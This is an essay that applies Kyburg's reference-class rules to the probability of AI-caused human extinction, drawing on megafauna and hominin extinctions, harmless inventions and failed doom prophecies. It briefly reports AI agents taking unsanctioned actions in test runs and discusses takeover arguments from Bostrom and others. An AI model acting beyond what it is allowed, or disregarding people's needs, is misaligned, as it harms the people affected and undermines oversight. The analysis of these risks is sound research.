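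Target properties less severe than extinction have usable frequencies. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute in August, records unsanctioned actions by AI agents on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. At the 1 per cent level, with the risk of error divided between the two limits, this gives an interval from about 0.03 to 0.17 for runs of that kind. To estimate the probability of extinction, the reasoner would also need to know how often such actions kill everyone. None ever has, but ten harmless cases are still compatible with a rate of up to 0.37.

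## What does the record of species displacement give?

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines could come to dominate humans as humans dominate other animals, through intelligence rather than strength. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and he writes that humanity's fate would likewise depend on machines if they surpassed human brains in general intelligence. Freitas-Groff quotes this passage to show that people already use displaced species as a guide to AI, though only informally.

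He also quotes a caution from Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher who writes about AI risk. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence may bring control only above some threshold, which humans crossed and chimpanzees did not.

Even if Bostrom is right about control, humanity could survive, as gorillas have, though they are endangered. To infer a probability of extinction from dependence, the reasoner needs to know how often species died out because humans arrived. Every figure from this record is conditional on the arrival of an AI more capable than people.

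### Losses after humans arrived

Freitas-Groff collected three figures on extinctions after humans spread around the world. About 34 per cent of large and medium-sized mammal species died out, along with 50 per cent of megafauna species and 67 per cent of megafauna genera. Megafauna here means mammals heavier than 44 kilograms, and a genus is a group of closely related species. The two megafauna figures come from Barnosky's *Megafauna biomass tradeoff as a driver of Quaternary and future extinctions* (2008), which dates the losses to between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago.

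The 34 per cent is lower than the 50 per cent mainly because it includes smaller animals. It comes from a count of 493 species on the continents, 168 of which died out:

| Body weight | Species | Died out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 kg | 215 | 23 | 11% |
| 50 to 150 kg | 113 | 41 | 36% |
| 150 to 400 kg | 86 | 47 | 55% |
| 400 to 1,000 kg | 46 | 31 | 67% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 33 | 26 | 79% |

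More recent work supports the pattern. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, list 57 plant-eating species of at least 1,000 kilograms, of which 11 survived. That 81 per cent loss is close to the figure in the last row of the table.

Most adult humans weigh between 50 and 150 kilograms. At the 1 per cent level, with the risk of error split between the two limits, 41 losses among 113 species give an interval of about [0.25, 0.49]. All species over 50 kilograms give [0.44, 0.60]. These intervals conflict, so specificity selects the class of human-sized mammals. Weight helps predict which animals died out after humans arrived, but there is no reason to think it would predict whether AI kills everyone. Kyburg's rules don't take into account why a narrower class differs from a wider one.

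*Homo sapiens* is the only living species of the genus *Homo*, so our species dies out if and only if our genus does. By the equivalence condition, both the rate for genera and the rate for species apply to us. If we take Barnosky's two figures as exact, they conflict, and because neither class contains the other, the result is a cover of 0.50 to 0.67. But biologists draw the boundaries between genera partly by convention, and the question is about a species, so the reasoner can sensibly leave genera out of her vocabulary and count species.

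The interval for human-sized mammals depends on the species being independent cases, which they were not. Sub-Saharan Africa lost 5 per cent of its species over ten kilograms, North America lost 66 per cent, and Australia and its neighbouring islands lost 68 per cent. A common explanation is that African animals had evolved alongside humans, while animals elsewhere had no experience of skilled hunters before meeting them. An AI that appears suddenly would put people in the position of the Australian animals, while one that improves over decades, as people learn to deal with it, would be more like the African case.

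Counting only extinctions also leaves out declines among the species that survived. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 living species to reconstruct their past numbers, and found declines in 91 per cent of them. The study estimates that the total number of large animals fell by more than 90 per cent over 50,000 years. A comparable decline in humans would be terrible, but it would not count as an AI catastrophe if catastrophe means extinction.

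### Did humans cause the extinctions?

Only extinctions that humans caused count as precedents. Many of the extinctions in the record came during the last ice age or the warming that followed it, and researchers have argued for two centuries about what caused them.

*The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers on why these large animals died out. Of these, 82 attributed the extinctions mainly to humans, 82 mainly to climate and 71 to both, while about a third named no main cause. Opinion varied by discipline and region. In ecology journals, 36 per cent of papers favoured humans and 17 per cent climate, while in journals of Quaternary science, which covers the last 2.6 million years, 31 per cent favoured climate and 15 per cent humans. Most studies of Eurasia and the Arctic favoured climate, but global studies overwhelmingly favoured humans, as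 did almost all studies of islands. Many papers deal with a single region or animal, so the equal totals don't mean that humans and climate killed equal numbers of species.

Svenning and colleagues argue that climate had little to do with the extinctions. Earth had gone through many earlier ice ages, some more severe, without losing its large animals in this way. Elephants and their relatives had lived through intense climate changes in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before vanishing from both. The losses also came at different times on different continents, and they were severe in places where the climate had changed relatively little, such as California and southern Australia.

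Two other studies support this view. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared losses country by country and found that their severity was closely tied to the history of human presence. The genome study found that human expansion explained the timing of the population declines better than climate did. However, members of one research group at Aarhus University worked on all three publications, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

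Direct evidence of hunting is scarce. *Destructive by nature?* notes that few archaeological sites contain megafauna remains, and that two sophisticated modelling studies recently reached opposite conclusions about the cause of the extinctions. *Australia's First Peoples* concludes that someone probably cut an extinct kangaroo's leg bone when it was already dry or fossilised, perhaps while collecting it. Researchers had earlier taken the cut as a sign of butchery. For South America, *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* calls the evidence inconclusive.

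In *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review published in August, Raia, Castiglione and colleagues (2026) hold that climate alone clearly can't explain the pattern of extinctions, but that climate and hunting together probably killed off some species. These cases should count as human-caused if people would also blame AI for killing a population that a war had already weakened.

The evidence that humans played a large part is stronger than the evidence that they didn't, mainly because nobody has explained why only the last of many ice ages would have been so deadly to large animals. But the reasoner needs to know how many of the 41 human-sized species died out because of humans, and the literature doesn't settle that. Her interval is [0.25, 0.49] if humans caused all 41 losses and [0, 0.04] if they caused none. If she takes no side, she can accept only that the rate lies between 0 and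 0.49.

### Counting victims or counting newcomers

All these figures are shares of the species that met humans. Freitas-Groff also considers how much damage newly capable species do on average. Humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven have never driven another species to extinction. He therefore divides the human figures by eight. He repeats the calculation with 450 primate species, and again with genera:

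| What he counted | Megafauna lost per newcomer |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% of species |
| Great ape species (8) | 6% of species |
| Primate species (450) | 0.1% of species |
| Great ape genera (4) | 17% of genera |
| Primate genera (72) | 0.9% of genera |

The division by eight describes a draw in two stages. Someone picks a great ape at random and then picks a megafauna species at random. The frequency with which the first wiped out the second is

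1/8 × 0.50 + 7/8 × 0 ≈ 0.06.

This is the right figure for a reasoner who knows only that AI will resemble some great ape in its power over other species. It reflects Carlsmith's point, because the harmless chimpanzee now counts as a newcomer too. But if she supposes that AI will have the kind of advantage over us that we have over other animals, specificity excludes the seven other apes. Only the pairs in which the newcomer is human remain, and the figure returns to 0.50. The evidence about extinctions is the same in both cases, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from what she supposes about AI.

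A more serious difficulty is that all the victims in the record met the same newcomer. A toxicologist who has seen one poison kill 168 of 493 rats knows a lot about that poison but very little about the next one. If AI is a new kind of newcomer, the number of newcomers in the record matters more than the number of victims.

If the reasoner treats the eight great apes as a sample of capable newcomers, one of which caused a mass extinction, then at the 1 per cent level the rate at which such newcomers cause mass extinctions could be from 0.0006 to 0.63. If each mass extinction kills half the species present, the chance that a given species dies out is between about 0.0003 and 0.32. The 6 per cent figure looks precise only because Freitas-Groff treats the living apes as the whole class. If she keeps only newcomers as capable as humans, she has a single case, which caused a mass extinction, and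 her interval for the rate is [0.01, 1].

Introduced mammals include many newcomers instead of one. Freitas-Groff's figures for them come from a 2004 study of birds on islands. Each additional species of mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and additional plant-eating mammals had no effect. If ten predators acted independently, the chance would rise by almost 6 points. These figures are far below those for megafauna, but they are weak evidence about an AI that can plan and that surpasses people in general ability, because rats and cats bring only a few abilities that the island's animals have never faced.

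The period matters as well as the unit. Half the megafauna species died out over about 47,000 years. At a constant rate, a species would have a 0.07 per cent chance of dying out in any fifty years. Freitas-Groff thinks AI might act much faster than a biological species, so he measures time in computation. He estimates how much computing human brains had done by the time of the extinctions, then asks how soon AI systems would have done as much. He gives this about a 25 per cent chance of happening within ten years and treats it as certain within fifty.

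For the fifty-year estimates, he gives this assumption half the weight. He gives the other half to the assumption that AI would move no faster than humans did, in which case the human record implies almost no extinctions in fifty years. Kyburg's reasoner can't average the two assumptions like this. She needs to know how fast AI would act before she can turn a record covering tens of thousands of years into a fifty-year probability. Otherwise her figures apply only to what AI eventually does.

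### Humanity's closest relatives

Humans are hominins, the group made up of us and our extinct relatives since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This class is much narrower than that of large mammals, so if the two records conflicted, the hominin record would take precedence by specificity.

At least five other hominin lineages were still alive after *Homo sapiens* evolved. They were the Neanderthals, the Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* on the Indonesian island of Flores, *Homo luzonensis* in the Philippines, and late *Homo erectus* on Java. All five have died out. If *Homo sapiens* caused every one of these extinctions, the interval is [0.40, 1].

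Scientists know most about the Neanderthals, but they still disagree about why they disappeared. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* dates the disappearance to between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans had spread through Eurasia. It sorts the proposed explanations, more than one of which could be correct, into four groups: population dynamics, environment, competition and interbreeding.

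The timing suggests that modern humans were involved in the Neanderthals' extinction, but Neanderthals may already have been vulnerable. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* finds that their range shrank and then expanded again. Most late European Neanderthals descended from a population that began to diversify in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago, which left them genetically very similar to each other. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* suggests that they had split into isolated groups. Either being trapped in worsening areas or losing contact with other groups might have been enough to cause their extinction.

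That study also finds no solid evidence that the two species confronted each other directly, though they may have competed for the same food and territory. Under an old principle in biology, two species with identical ways of life can't coexist indefinitely in the same environment. Freitas-Groff says the principle resembles some arguments about AI but seems to have little empirical support. Raia and colleagues think abrupt cooling may have driven several species of *Homo* to extinction, partly by worsening competition between them.

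Interbreeding makes it unclear whether Neanderthals have the target property. *Human dispersal into East Eurasia* describes how researchers first compared a short stretch of maternally inherited Neanderthal DNA with that of people around the world. The Neanderthal sequence fell outside the range of modern variation, which suggested that Neanderthals had left no descendants. Later whole-genome studies showed that the two species had interbred, and most people outside Africa still carry some Neanderthal DNA. The genetic dilution model shows how repeated arrivals of small groups of modern humans could have absorbed the Neanderthals over time. A lineage that disappears this way has living descendants, so it is a poor precedent for an event in which everyone dies.

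Much less is known about *Homo floresiensis*. Its youngest known bones are about 60,000 years old and the youngest stone tools attributed to it about 50,000, so it may have died out before modern humans reached Flores or soon after. The youngest known fossils of *Homo erectus* on Java are more than 100,000 years old, and that population probably disappeared before modern humans arrived. DNA shows that *Homo sapiens* met the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, but it provides no such evidence for the other three lineages.

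On a sceptical count, *Homo sapiens* caused only one extinction, that of the Neanderthals, out of some 18 species of *Homo*, which gives an interval of roughly [0, 0.35]. But most of those species died out before *Homo sapiens* existed, so they don't belong in the reference class. Removing them leaves one extinction among at most five lineages, which gives a far wider interval.

The table compares these counts with the interval for human-sized mammals, on the assumption that humans caused all 41 of those losses. When every lineage has the target property, the whole 1 per cent risk of error applies to the lower limit.

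| Extinctions due to *Homo sapiens* | Hominin interval | Conflicts with [0.25, 0.49]? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 lineages | 0.40 to 1 | yes | 0.40 to 1 |
| 2 of 2 known to have met it | 0.10 to 1 | no | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| 1 of 5 lineages | 0.001 to 0.81 | no | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| 1 of about 18 species | 0.0003 to 0.35 | yes | 0.0003 to 0.35 |

The hominin record takes precedence over the wider record for large mammals only in the first and last rows. For the first row, the reasoner must know that *Homo sapiens* met all five lineages and caused all their extinctions. For the last, she must count species that can't have met *Homo sapiens*. In the two middle rows, the hominin sample is so small that its interval contains the one for large mammals, so the strength rule selects the wider class.

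She doesn't know which hominin extinctions *Homo sapiens* caused. The evidence is compatible with its having caused all of them or none, so the interval for hominins is [0, 1]. That interval conflicts with no other, so the hominin class has no effect on the probability. A reasoner who also takes no side on the cause of the megafauna extinctions gets [0, 0.49].

### People design AI and can see it coming

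One objection to the comparison is that AI would not kill in the ways that humans did. Hunting and disease probably account for many of the extinctions, and an AI would not need to hunt people for food. Freitas-Groff replies that hunting and disease are particular ways in which a species expands and uses its surroundings without regard for its neighbours. An AI could use the resources people need with the same disregard. His reply is reasonable if AI has no regard for people, but that is one of the main points in dispute.

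People design AI systems and can try to give them goals that favour human survival, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans wanted. Freitas-Groff accepts that this difference might make the figures from other species too high. But he leans slightly towards thinking they are too low, because AI's absolute level of intelligence may matter as well as its lead over us, especially if AI systems can improve themselves.

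The animal record does show that the preferences of the dominant species matter. The aurochs is extinct in the wild, but its domesticated descendants, cattle, survive because people found them useful. More recently, Europeans have become more willing to live alongside large wild animals. Svenning and colleagues report that since the 1960s the number of wolves in Europe has grown by more than 1,800 per cent, and the number of European bison by more than 16,000 per cent. These recoveries give some support to the hope that a more capable agent with suitable preferences would spare us, but they depended on people changing their minds before the last wolves and bison were gone.

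People also have the advantage of a warning, which no other species in the record had. They have discussed the danger from AI for decades, and they could decide to build it more slowly or not at all. The warning helps only if they act on it, and companies or countries that compete to build AI may each have reasons to continue even when they see the risk.

Neither difference affects the interval under Kyburg's rules, because the record contains no species that had either advantage.

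## What does the record of doom predictions give?

People have been predicting the end of the world for about two thousand years, and it has not ended. Critics often treat this record as a reason to doubt warnings about AI. In Kyburg's terms, this is a direct inference. The reference class is predictions of doom, the target property is coming true, and the prediction that AI will kill everyone is the latest member of the class.

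### The argument from false alarms

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964 The New Republic announced an age of famine, and in the early 1970s other writers held that the Earth, which now has eight billion people, could not sustain four billion. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the zoologist who predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. It quotes Ehrlich's former supporter Stewart Brand, who asked how many years the world has to go on before people admit that the reason for expecting its end was wrong. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who likened fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee.

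The argument also appeared in reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI smarter than people would kill us all. Ball (2025) opens his Spectator review, *The end is nigh*, by saying that most people who scream that the sky is falling "can safely be ignored". He makes an exception for Yudkowsky because Yudkowsky is influential, and mainly complains that the book never explains why safeguards would have to fail. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* attacks Yudkowsky's own record, reporting that in 1996 he predicted that computers would overtake human intelligence in 2021, soon changed the date to 2025, and also expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010. Three failures by one person give an interval from 0 to 0.78, which excludes very little.

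Other reviewers thought the record was irrelevant. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* holds that all that matters is whether the book's claim is correct. The review on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, complains about people who cite one failed prediction as if it proved that all predictions fail.

Ben Landau-Taylor gives a fuller version of the argument in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). In his account, intellectuals start by describing something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, on weaker assumptions but with careful caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. The public worries for twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, often without anyone refuting the original argument. Landau-Taylor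 thinks fears of nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming all followed this course, and that fear of AI has begun to follow it. He adds that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

Landau-Taylor found no popular fear before the First World War that technology would end civilisation. The closest he found was Victorian intellectuals' worry that coal would run out. On his account, predictions of technological doom go back only about a century. Older predictions of the end were almost all religious. This conflicts with the investor Sarah Guo's claim that people once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world.

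### Counting the predictions

*The AI Apocalypse*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, compares AI warnings with an online list of more than 200 claims about when the world will end. By October 2026, the dates of 180 entries had passed without the world ending. These entries range from a Jewish revolt against Rome in the year 66 to a South African pastor's prediction of the Rapture in 2025. Sorting them by kind takes some judgement because many astrologers were also devout.

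| Kind of prediction | Entries | Interval at the 1 per cent level |
|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies | about 145 | 0 to 0.03 |
| Astrologers, psychics, UFO groups and rumours | about 30 | 0 to 0.14 |
| Scientific warnings of the end | 3 | 0 to 0.78 |
| Scientific or technical warnings of lesser disasters | 2 | 0 to 0.90 |
| All | 180 | 0 to 0.025 |

The three scientific warnings of the end all concern comets. The other two warnings are a prediction in a 1974 book that a great earthquake would strike California when the planets lined up in 1982, and the fear that computers would crash on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Programmers had spent years repairing that fault, so the quiet New Year doesn't show that the warning was mistaken.

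A hundred failures would give an interval from 0 to 0.045, and the whole list gives 0 to 0.025. But the entries are not independent. Three Americans, Herbert Armstrong, Harold Camping and Edgar Whisenant, account for twelve of them, because each named a new date when the previous one passed. Many other prophets relied on a shared belief that the world would last 6,000 years. If the list contains only 60 independent predictions, the upper limit is 0.074.

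The choice of unit matters even more. Most entries name a single day or year, whereas someone who wants the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 is asking about 74 separate years. If a prediction for any one of those years has a 0.025 chance of coming true, and the years are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.025)^74 ≈ 0.85.

A record that sceptics find reassuring is therefore compatible with a risk of up to 85 per cent by the end of the century.

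### A list of failures

Only survivors could have compiled this list, so it could not include a true prediction of human extinction. Survival is still some evidence, as it was for the prisoner facing the firing squad, and the problem doesn't affect the whole list. Most entries are predictions of the return of Christ, the Last Judgement or a thousand-year reign of peace, and people might have lived to record some of those events. The followers of the American preacher William Miller, for example, looked forward to Christ's return in 1844, and one of them later lamented that their "fondest hopes and expectations were blasted", as the Claremont Review of Books recalls. But predictions like Miller's have the wrong target property, because they are not about extinction.

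The list also leaves out most warnings of disasters smaller than the end of the world, including warnings that came true. One entry records that many Europeans thought the plague of 1346 to 1351 was the end of time. It appears on the list as a false alarm, although the plague killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people.

These failures are weak evidence about AI for a more basic reason. Imagine a man who announces every evening that his neighbour's house will burn down that night. After a thousand nights without a fire, the upper limit on the rate is 0.005. Because he knows nothing about the house, this figure only limits how often it catches fire on an ordinary night, and it is a poor guide to the risk once the neighbour starts storing petrol in the kitchen. Likewise, a prophet who works out a date from the Book of Revelation picks it without regard to any physical danger. The failure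 of 180 such predictions shows that the world is unlikely to end on an arbitrary date, which we already knew from humanity's survival.

Kyburg's rules would still have us use the whole list. AI warnings belong with the scientific ones, but the interval for that class, 0 to 0.78, contains the interval for the whole list, 0 to 0.025. The two therefore don't conflict, and the strength rule selects the broad class, as it did with the pencils. Absurdly, anyone could then lower the probability of AI catastrophe by publishing false prophecies, without changing anything about AI. Another 279 would bring the record to 459 cases and the upper limit below 1 per cent.

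### Warnings from specialists

A better match for today's AI warnings would be past warnings from specialists that something in their own field would kill everyone. The list has one clear candidate, from the French astronomer Camille Flammarion, who said that gas from Halley's Comet would permeate the atmosphere in 1910 and "possibly snuff out all life". Because he said only "possibly", his prediction was not strictly false.

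Specialists not on the list have mostly given conditional warnings. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard drew attention to the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread fallout that would stay lethal for years. Nobody built one, and Palladium adds that the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. In the 1980s scientists warned of a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block the sun and cause famines that might kill billions. Landau-Taylor thinks their models have done badly. Smoke from the oil fires of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and wildfire smoke that reached the stratosphere in 2017 cleared sooner than the models implied. These cases test parts of the theory, but only a nuclear war would test the warning itself.

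A conditional warning can fail only if its condition is met. The warning in Yudkowsky and Soares's title is also conditional, since it says what will happen if anyone builds such an AI. Counting Flammarion, Szilard and the nuclear winter scientists as three failures gives an interval from 0 to 0.78. Leaving out Szilard and the nuclear winter scientists, whose warnings were conditional, widens it to 0 to 0.99, and leaving out Flammarion as well widens it to 0 to 1.

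Some sceptics doubt that specialists' predictions of doom should have their own reference class. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* suggests that you should trust your doctor over an eight-year-old to read a scan, but may want to give the two equal weight on whether an apocalypse is coming. Doctors do learn from feedback on their scans, which nobody gets on an apocalypse. But a specialist's warning usually rests on claims about how a technology works, and other specialists can check those claims long before any disaster.

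### Warnings that came true

The count changes if the target property is that the disaster occurred at all, even if it fell far short of extinction. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, gave a similar warning. War came seven years later, and bombers devastated London, Dresden and Tokyo. Baldwin was right about the war and the bombing, but European civilisation survived. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths.

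A critic's wording of the target can also make a nearly correct warning count as a false alarm. Lewis counts a 2019 warning as wrong because it said the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, and Covid-19 killed seven million. That figure includes only reported deaths, and estimates based on excess mortality are at least twice as high. The pandemic began within about a year of the warning.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as cases in which prophecies of mass death came true. He also names dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. He even defends monarchs' fear that coffee houses would breed revolution, because people who met in them did help to bring about revolutions in England and France.

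Landau-Taylor's essay covers six popular fears that preceded AI: the new weapons of the interwar years, nuclear war, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. If the target property is the end of civilisation, none of the six has come true and the interval is 0 to 0.54. If it is a disaster of the general kind that people feared, the Second World War makes the count one in six. With the risk of error divided between the two limits, the interval is then about 0.001 to 0.75. If the harm from global warming already qualifies too, the count is two in six and the interval is 0.02 to 0.86.

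Neither writer took a fair sample. Landau-Taylor chose fears that had become popular, to explain why they keep failing to come true, and Alexander chose counterexamples. Alexander argues that the sceptic needs to show that false alarms are more common than dangers people ignored, which would require an unbiased survey of both. He thinks no one has done such a survey and that it may be impossible. Even a perfect survey would give only the frequency of disasters, and the reasoner would still have to find out how often a disaster kills everyone.

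### Credibility and truth

A failed prediction is a reason to trust the predictor less, but it is a reason to think their next prediction false only if they do worse than guessing. Someone who announces a fire every night has no credibility, but their announcements don't make a fire less likely.

A forecaster's credibility is also specific to a subject. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because skill at forecasting elections doesn't carry over to forecasting the arrival of aliens. By the same reasoning, Ehrlich's errors about famine are weak evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement of AI.

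The two also give reasons why forecasts of extinction from AI may be too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who work on AI safety may give high estimates to show their commitment. These are reasons to give the forecasts less weight, but they don't show how dangerous AI is.

A careful sceptic can accept all of this and still claim, more modestly, that a persuasive argument for doom is weak evidence of doom. Landau-Taylor points out that stories in which technology destroys us have a large audience, so people will keep producing them whether or not the danger is real. Many intelligent people found Baldwin and Ehrlich convincing. If persuasive arguments for doom appear almost as often when there is no danger as when there is, finding one should hardly change anybody's mind. Landau-Taylor concludes that we should insist on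 an argument with no missing steps. Similarly, the astronomer Carl Sagan, who himself helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, held that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake (quoted by Beard and colleagues).

This is a good reply, and the objections to the count don't defeat it, because it needs only some examples of convincing arguments that failed. But it removes a reason for believing in the danger without giving a reason to think the danger is small. It may also apply to arguments for safety, since Alexander notes that people are prone to ignore problems that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix, which makes them ready to accept reassurance too.

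The modest claim also fits Kyburg's theory better than the count of prophets does. A reasoner who follows Kyburg can use an argument only once it supports a frequency she accepts, and past false alarms give her reason to be strict about which arguments meet that standard. The false alarms can justify this strictness without serving as a reference class for AI catastrophe, and she should leave the prophets' 0.025 out of her calculation.

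## What interval results when all the classes are put together?

Nobody appears to have published an application of Kyburg's rules to AI or any other existential risk, so the combined calculation below is new, though it uses published figures. Two works come fairly close. Freitas-Groff combines his reference classes by weighted averages rather than by Kyburg's rules. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) promotes ways of handling uncertainty about AI without asking experts for a probability.

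The reasoner can combine statistics only if they all bear on the same statement. Here the statement is that AI causes human extinction within fifty years of its arrival. The record of inventions already covers fifty years. To use the record of species, she has to suppose that an AI more capable than people arrives and that any harm it does happens within fifty years. To use the record of predictions, she has to imagine a flat prediction with the same content and deadline.

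Past prophecies are poor evidence about AI, but the runs below include them because sceptics rely on them and it is useful to see how much they change the result.

### Species, inventions and predictions

Specificity can settle a conflict between two reference classes if one contains the other. For a question about a penguin, for example, statistics on penguins override statistics on birds. Specificity can't settle a conflict between the record of species and the record of inventions, because neither class contains the other.

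In *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge*, Kyburg discusses a simple case of this kind. Half the balls in a room are black, so half of all choosings from the room yield a black ball. The next ball chosen will come from an urn where 80 per cent are black. The 80 per cent should clearly take priority, but Kyburg's subset principle does not cover the case, because the balls in the urn are not a subset of the choosings. He therefore widened the principle. The figure for the urn displaces the figure for choosings if the reasoner knows of a narrower class of choosings that includes this one and has the same frequency of 80 per cent. Choosings from that urn would qualify if she has reason to think they reflect its contents, though Kyburg pointed out that they might not.

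For the species record to displace the record of inventions in this way, the reasoner would need a narrower class of inventions that includes AI and whose members cause extinction as often as humans did. The obvious candidate is the class of inventions more capable than their inventors. AI would be the first member of that class, so there is no known frequency with which its members cause extinction.

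She could instead rewrite both records to cover the same kind of thing, such as pairs of a species and a threat it faced. The record of inventions then pairs humanity with each invention, and the species record pairs each animal species with humans. If she describes the second class as species facing a more capable newcomer, the pair of humanity and AI belongs to both classes. But neither class contains the other, so she is in the same position as with the Quaker Republican.

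Pooling the two records doesn't resolve their disagreement either. The 493 mammal species and 81 inventions make 574 cases, with 168 extinctions, which gives an interval of about [0.25, 0.34] at the 1 per cent level. This conflicts with the interval for each smaller class, so the specificity rule would exclude the pooled interval.

### Would joint statistics help?

The richness rule would settle the conflict if she had a joint distribution that gave the frequency of extinction among species that faced an invention more capable than themselves and had predicted that it would kill them. Humanity and AI would be the only such case on record, and nobody knows how it will turn out. The interval is therefore [0, 1], which doesn't conflict with any other interval, so the richness rule doesn't delete any of them.

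Someone who favours the species record might try to construct the missing distribution in two stages, as Kyburg did with his urns. In the first stage an invention either becomes an agent more capable than people or remains a tool. In the second it causes extinction at the rate for its type. None of the 81 inventions became such an agent, so at the 1 per cent level the share that do is at most 0.055. With an extinction rate of up to 0.67 for the agents and 0.055 for the tools, the overall rate is at most

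0.055 × 0.67 + 0.945 × 0.055 ≈ 0.089.

If the reasoner supposes that AI becomes such an agent, the first stage is no longer needed. The answer is then the species interval alone, and the reasoner would exclude the record of inventions under the richness rule.

This argument fails at the second stage. Kyburg could calculate the frequency of black draws because he stipulated the contents of every urn. The reasoner has no record of what happens when an invention surpasses its inventors. She would have to use the rate for animals that met humans, but the two sides disagree about whether that rate applies to AI.

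### Five combinations

The resulting interval therefore depends on strength alone. The record of 81 harmless inventions gives [0, 0.055], and a hundred failed predictions give [0, 0.045]. For large mammals lost after humans arrived, the runs use [0.34, 0.67], the range of Freitas-Groff's three figures. Strictly, specificity would remove the 0.34, because it describes a wider group that includes the megafauna, but the lower end of this range does not affect any of the results below.

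| Case | Intervals | Conflicts | Kyburg's rule | Modified algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inventions [0, 0.055], predictions [0, 0.045] | None | [0, 0.045] | [0, 0.045] |
| 2 | Case 1 plus megafauna [0.34, 0.67] | Megafauna with both others | [0, 0.67] | [0, 0.67] |
| 3 | Case 1 plus hominins [0.40, 1] | Hominins with both others | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 4 | Case 1 plus great apes, exactly 0.0625 | Great apes with both others | [0, 0.0625] | [0, 0.0625] |
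| 5 | Case 2 plus a vague class [0.08, 0.98] | Megafauna and the vague class, each with inventions and predictions | [0, 0.98] | [0, 0.67] |

In case 1 the intervals are nested, so the reasoner takes the narrower one. In case 2 the megafauna interval conflicts with both of the others. Any difference set that contains one of the three must contain all three, so the only cover runs from 0 to 0.67. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg note that any of the classes that contributed to the cover could be the correct reference class.

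Case 3 replaces the megafauna with humanity's closest relatives, as specificity requires if *Homo sapiens* wiped out all five hominin lineages. The resulting interval excludes no probability. Case 4 uses the figure for a great ape chosen at random, which drops the assumption that AI's advantage over us resembles our advantage over other animals.

The vague class in case 5 could arise from a small sample, for example if someone established that *Homo sapiens* caused the extinction of three of the five hominin lineages. With so few cases, the interval at the 1 per cent level runs from 0.08 to 0.98. It contains the megafauna interval, so specificity doesn't apply and both remain on the list. Under Kyburg's rule, the vague interval conflicts with the two that start at 0, so the cover must include it. The modified algorithm discards it because the narrower megafauna interval lies inside it. The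 modified answer is better here because five cases consistent with a much larger record shouldn't raise the upper limit from 0.67 to 0.98.

The two methods agree in case 2 even though some of its intervals are nested. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg explain that this happens when the narrowest intervals lie at the ends of the range. Strong evidence that points in opposite directions gives a weak conclusion under either method.

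In all five cases, the lower limit comes from a zero-event class. In cases 2 to 5, the upper limit comes from a class of species. Freitas-Groff notes a similar pattern in his own figures and remarks that the more we rely on humans' effect on other animals as evidence, the more we should worry about AI.

Adding the species record also makes the length of the other records irrelevant. On its own, a list of ten million harmless patents would reduce the upper limit to almost 0. In case 2, neither that list nor more false prophecies would change anything, because their intervals would still start at 0 and conflict with the megafauna interval. This removes the absurd results that the strength rule gave for pencils and prophets, but only because the 81 inventions and hundred predictions now contribute nothing except the lower limit of 0.

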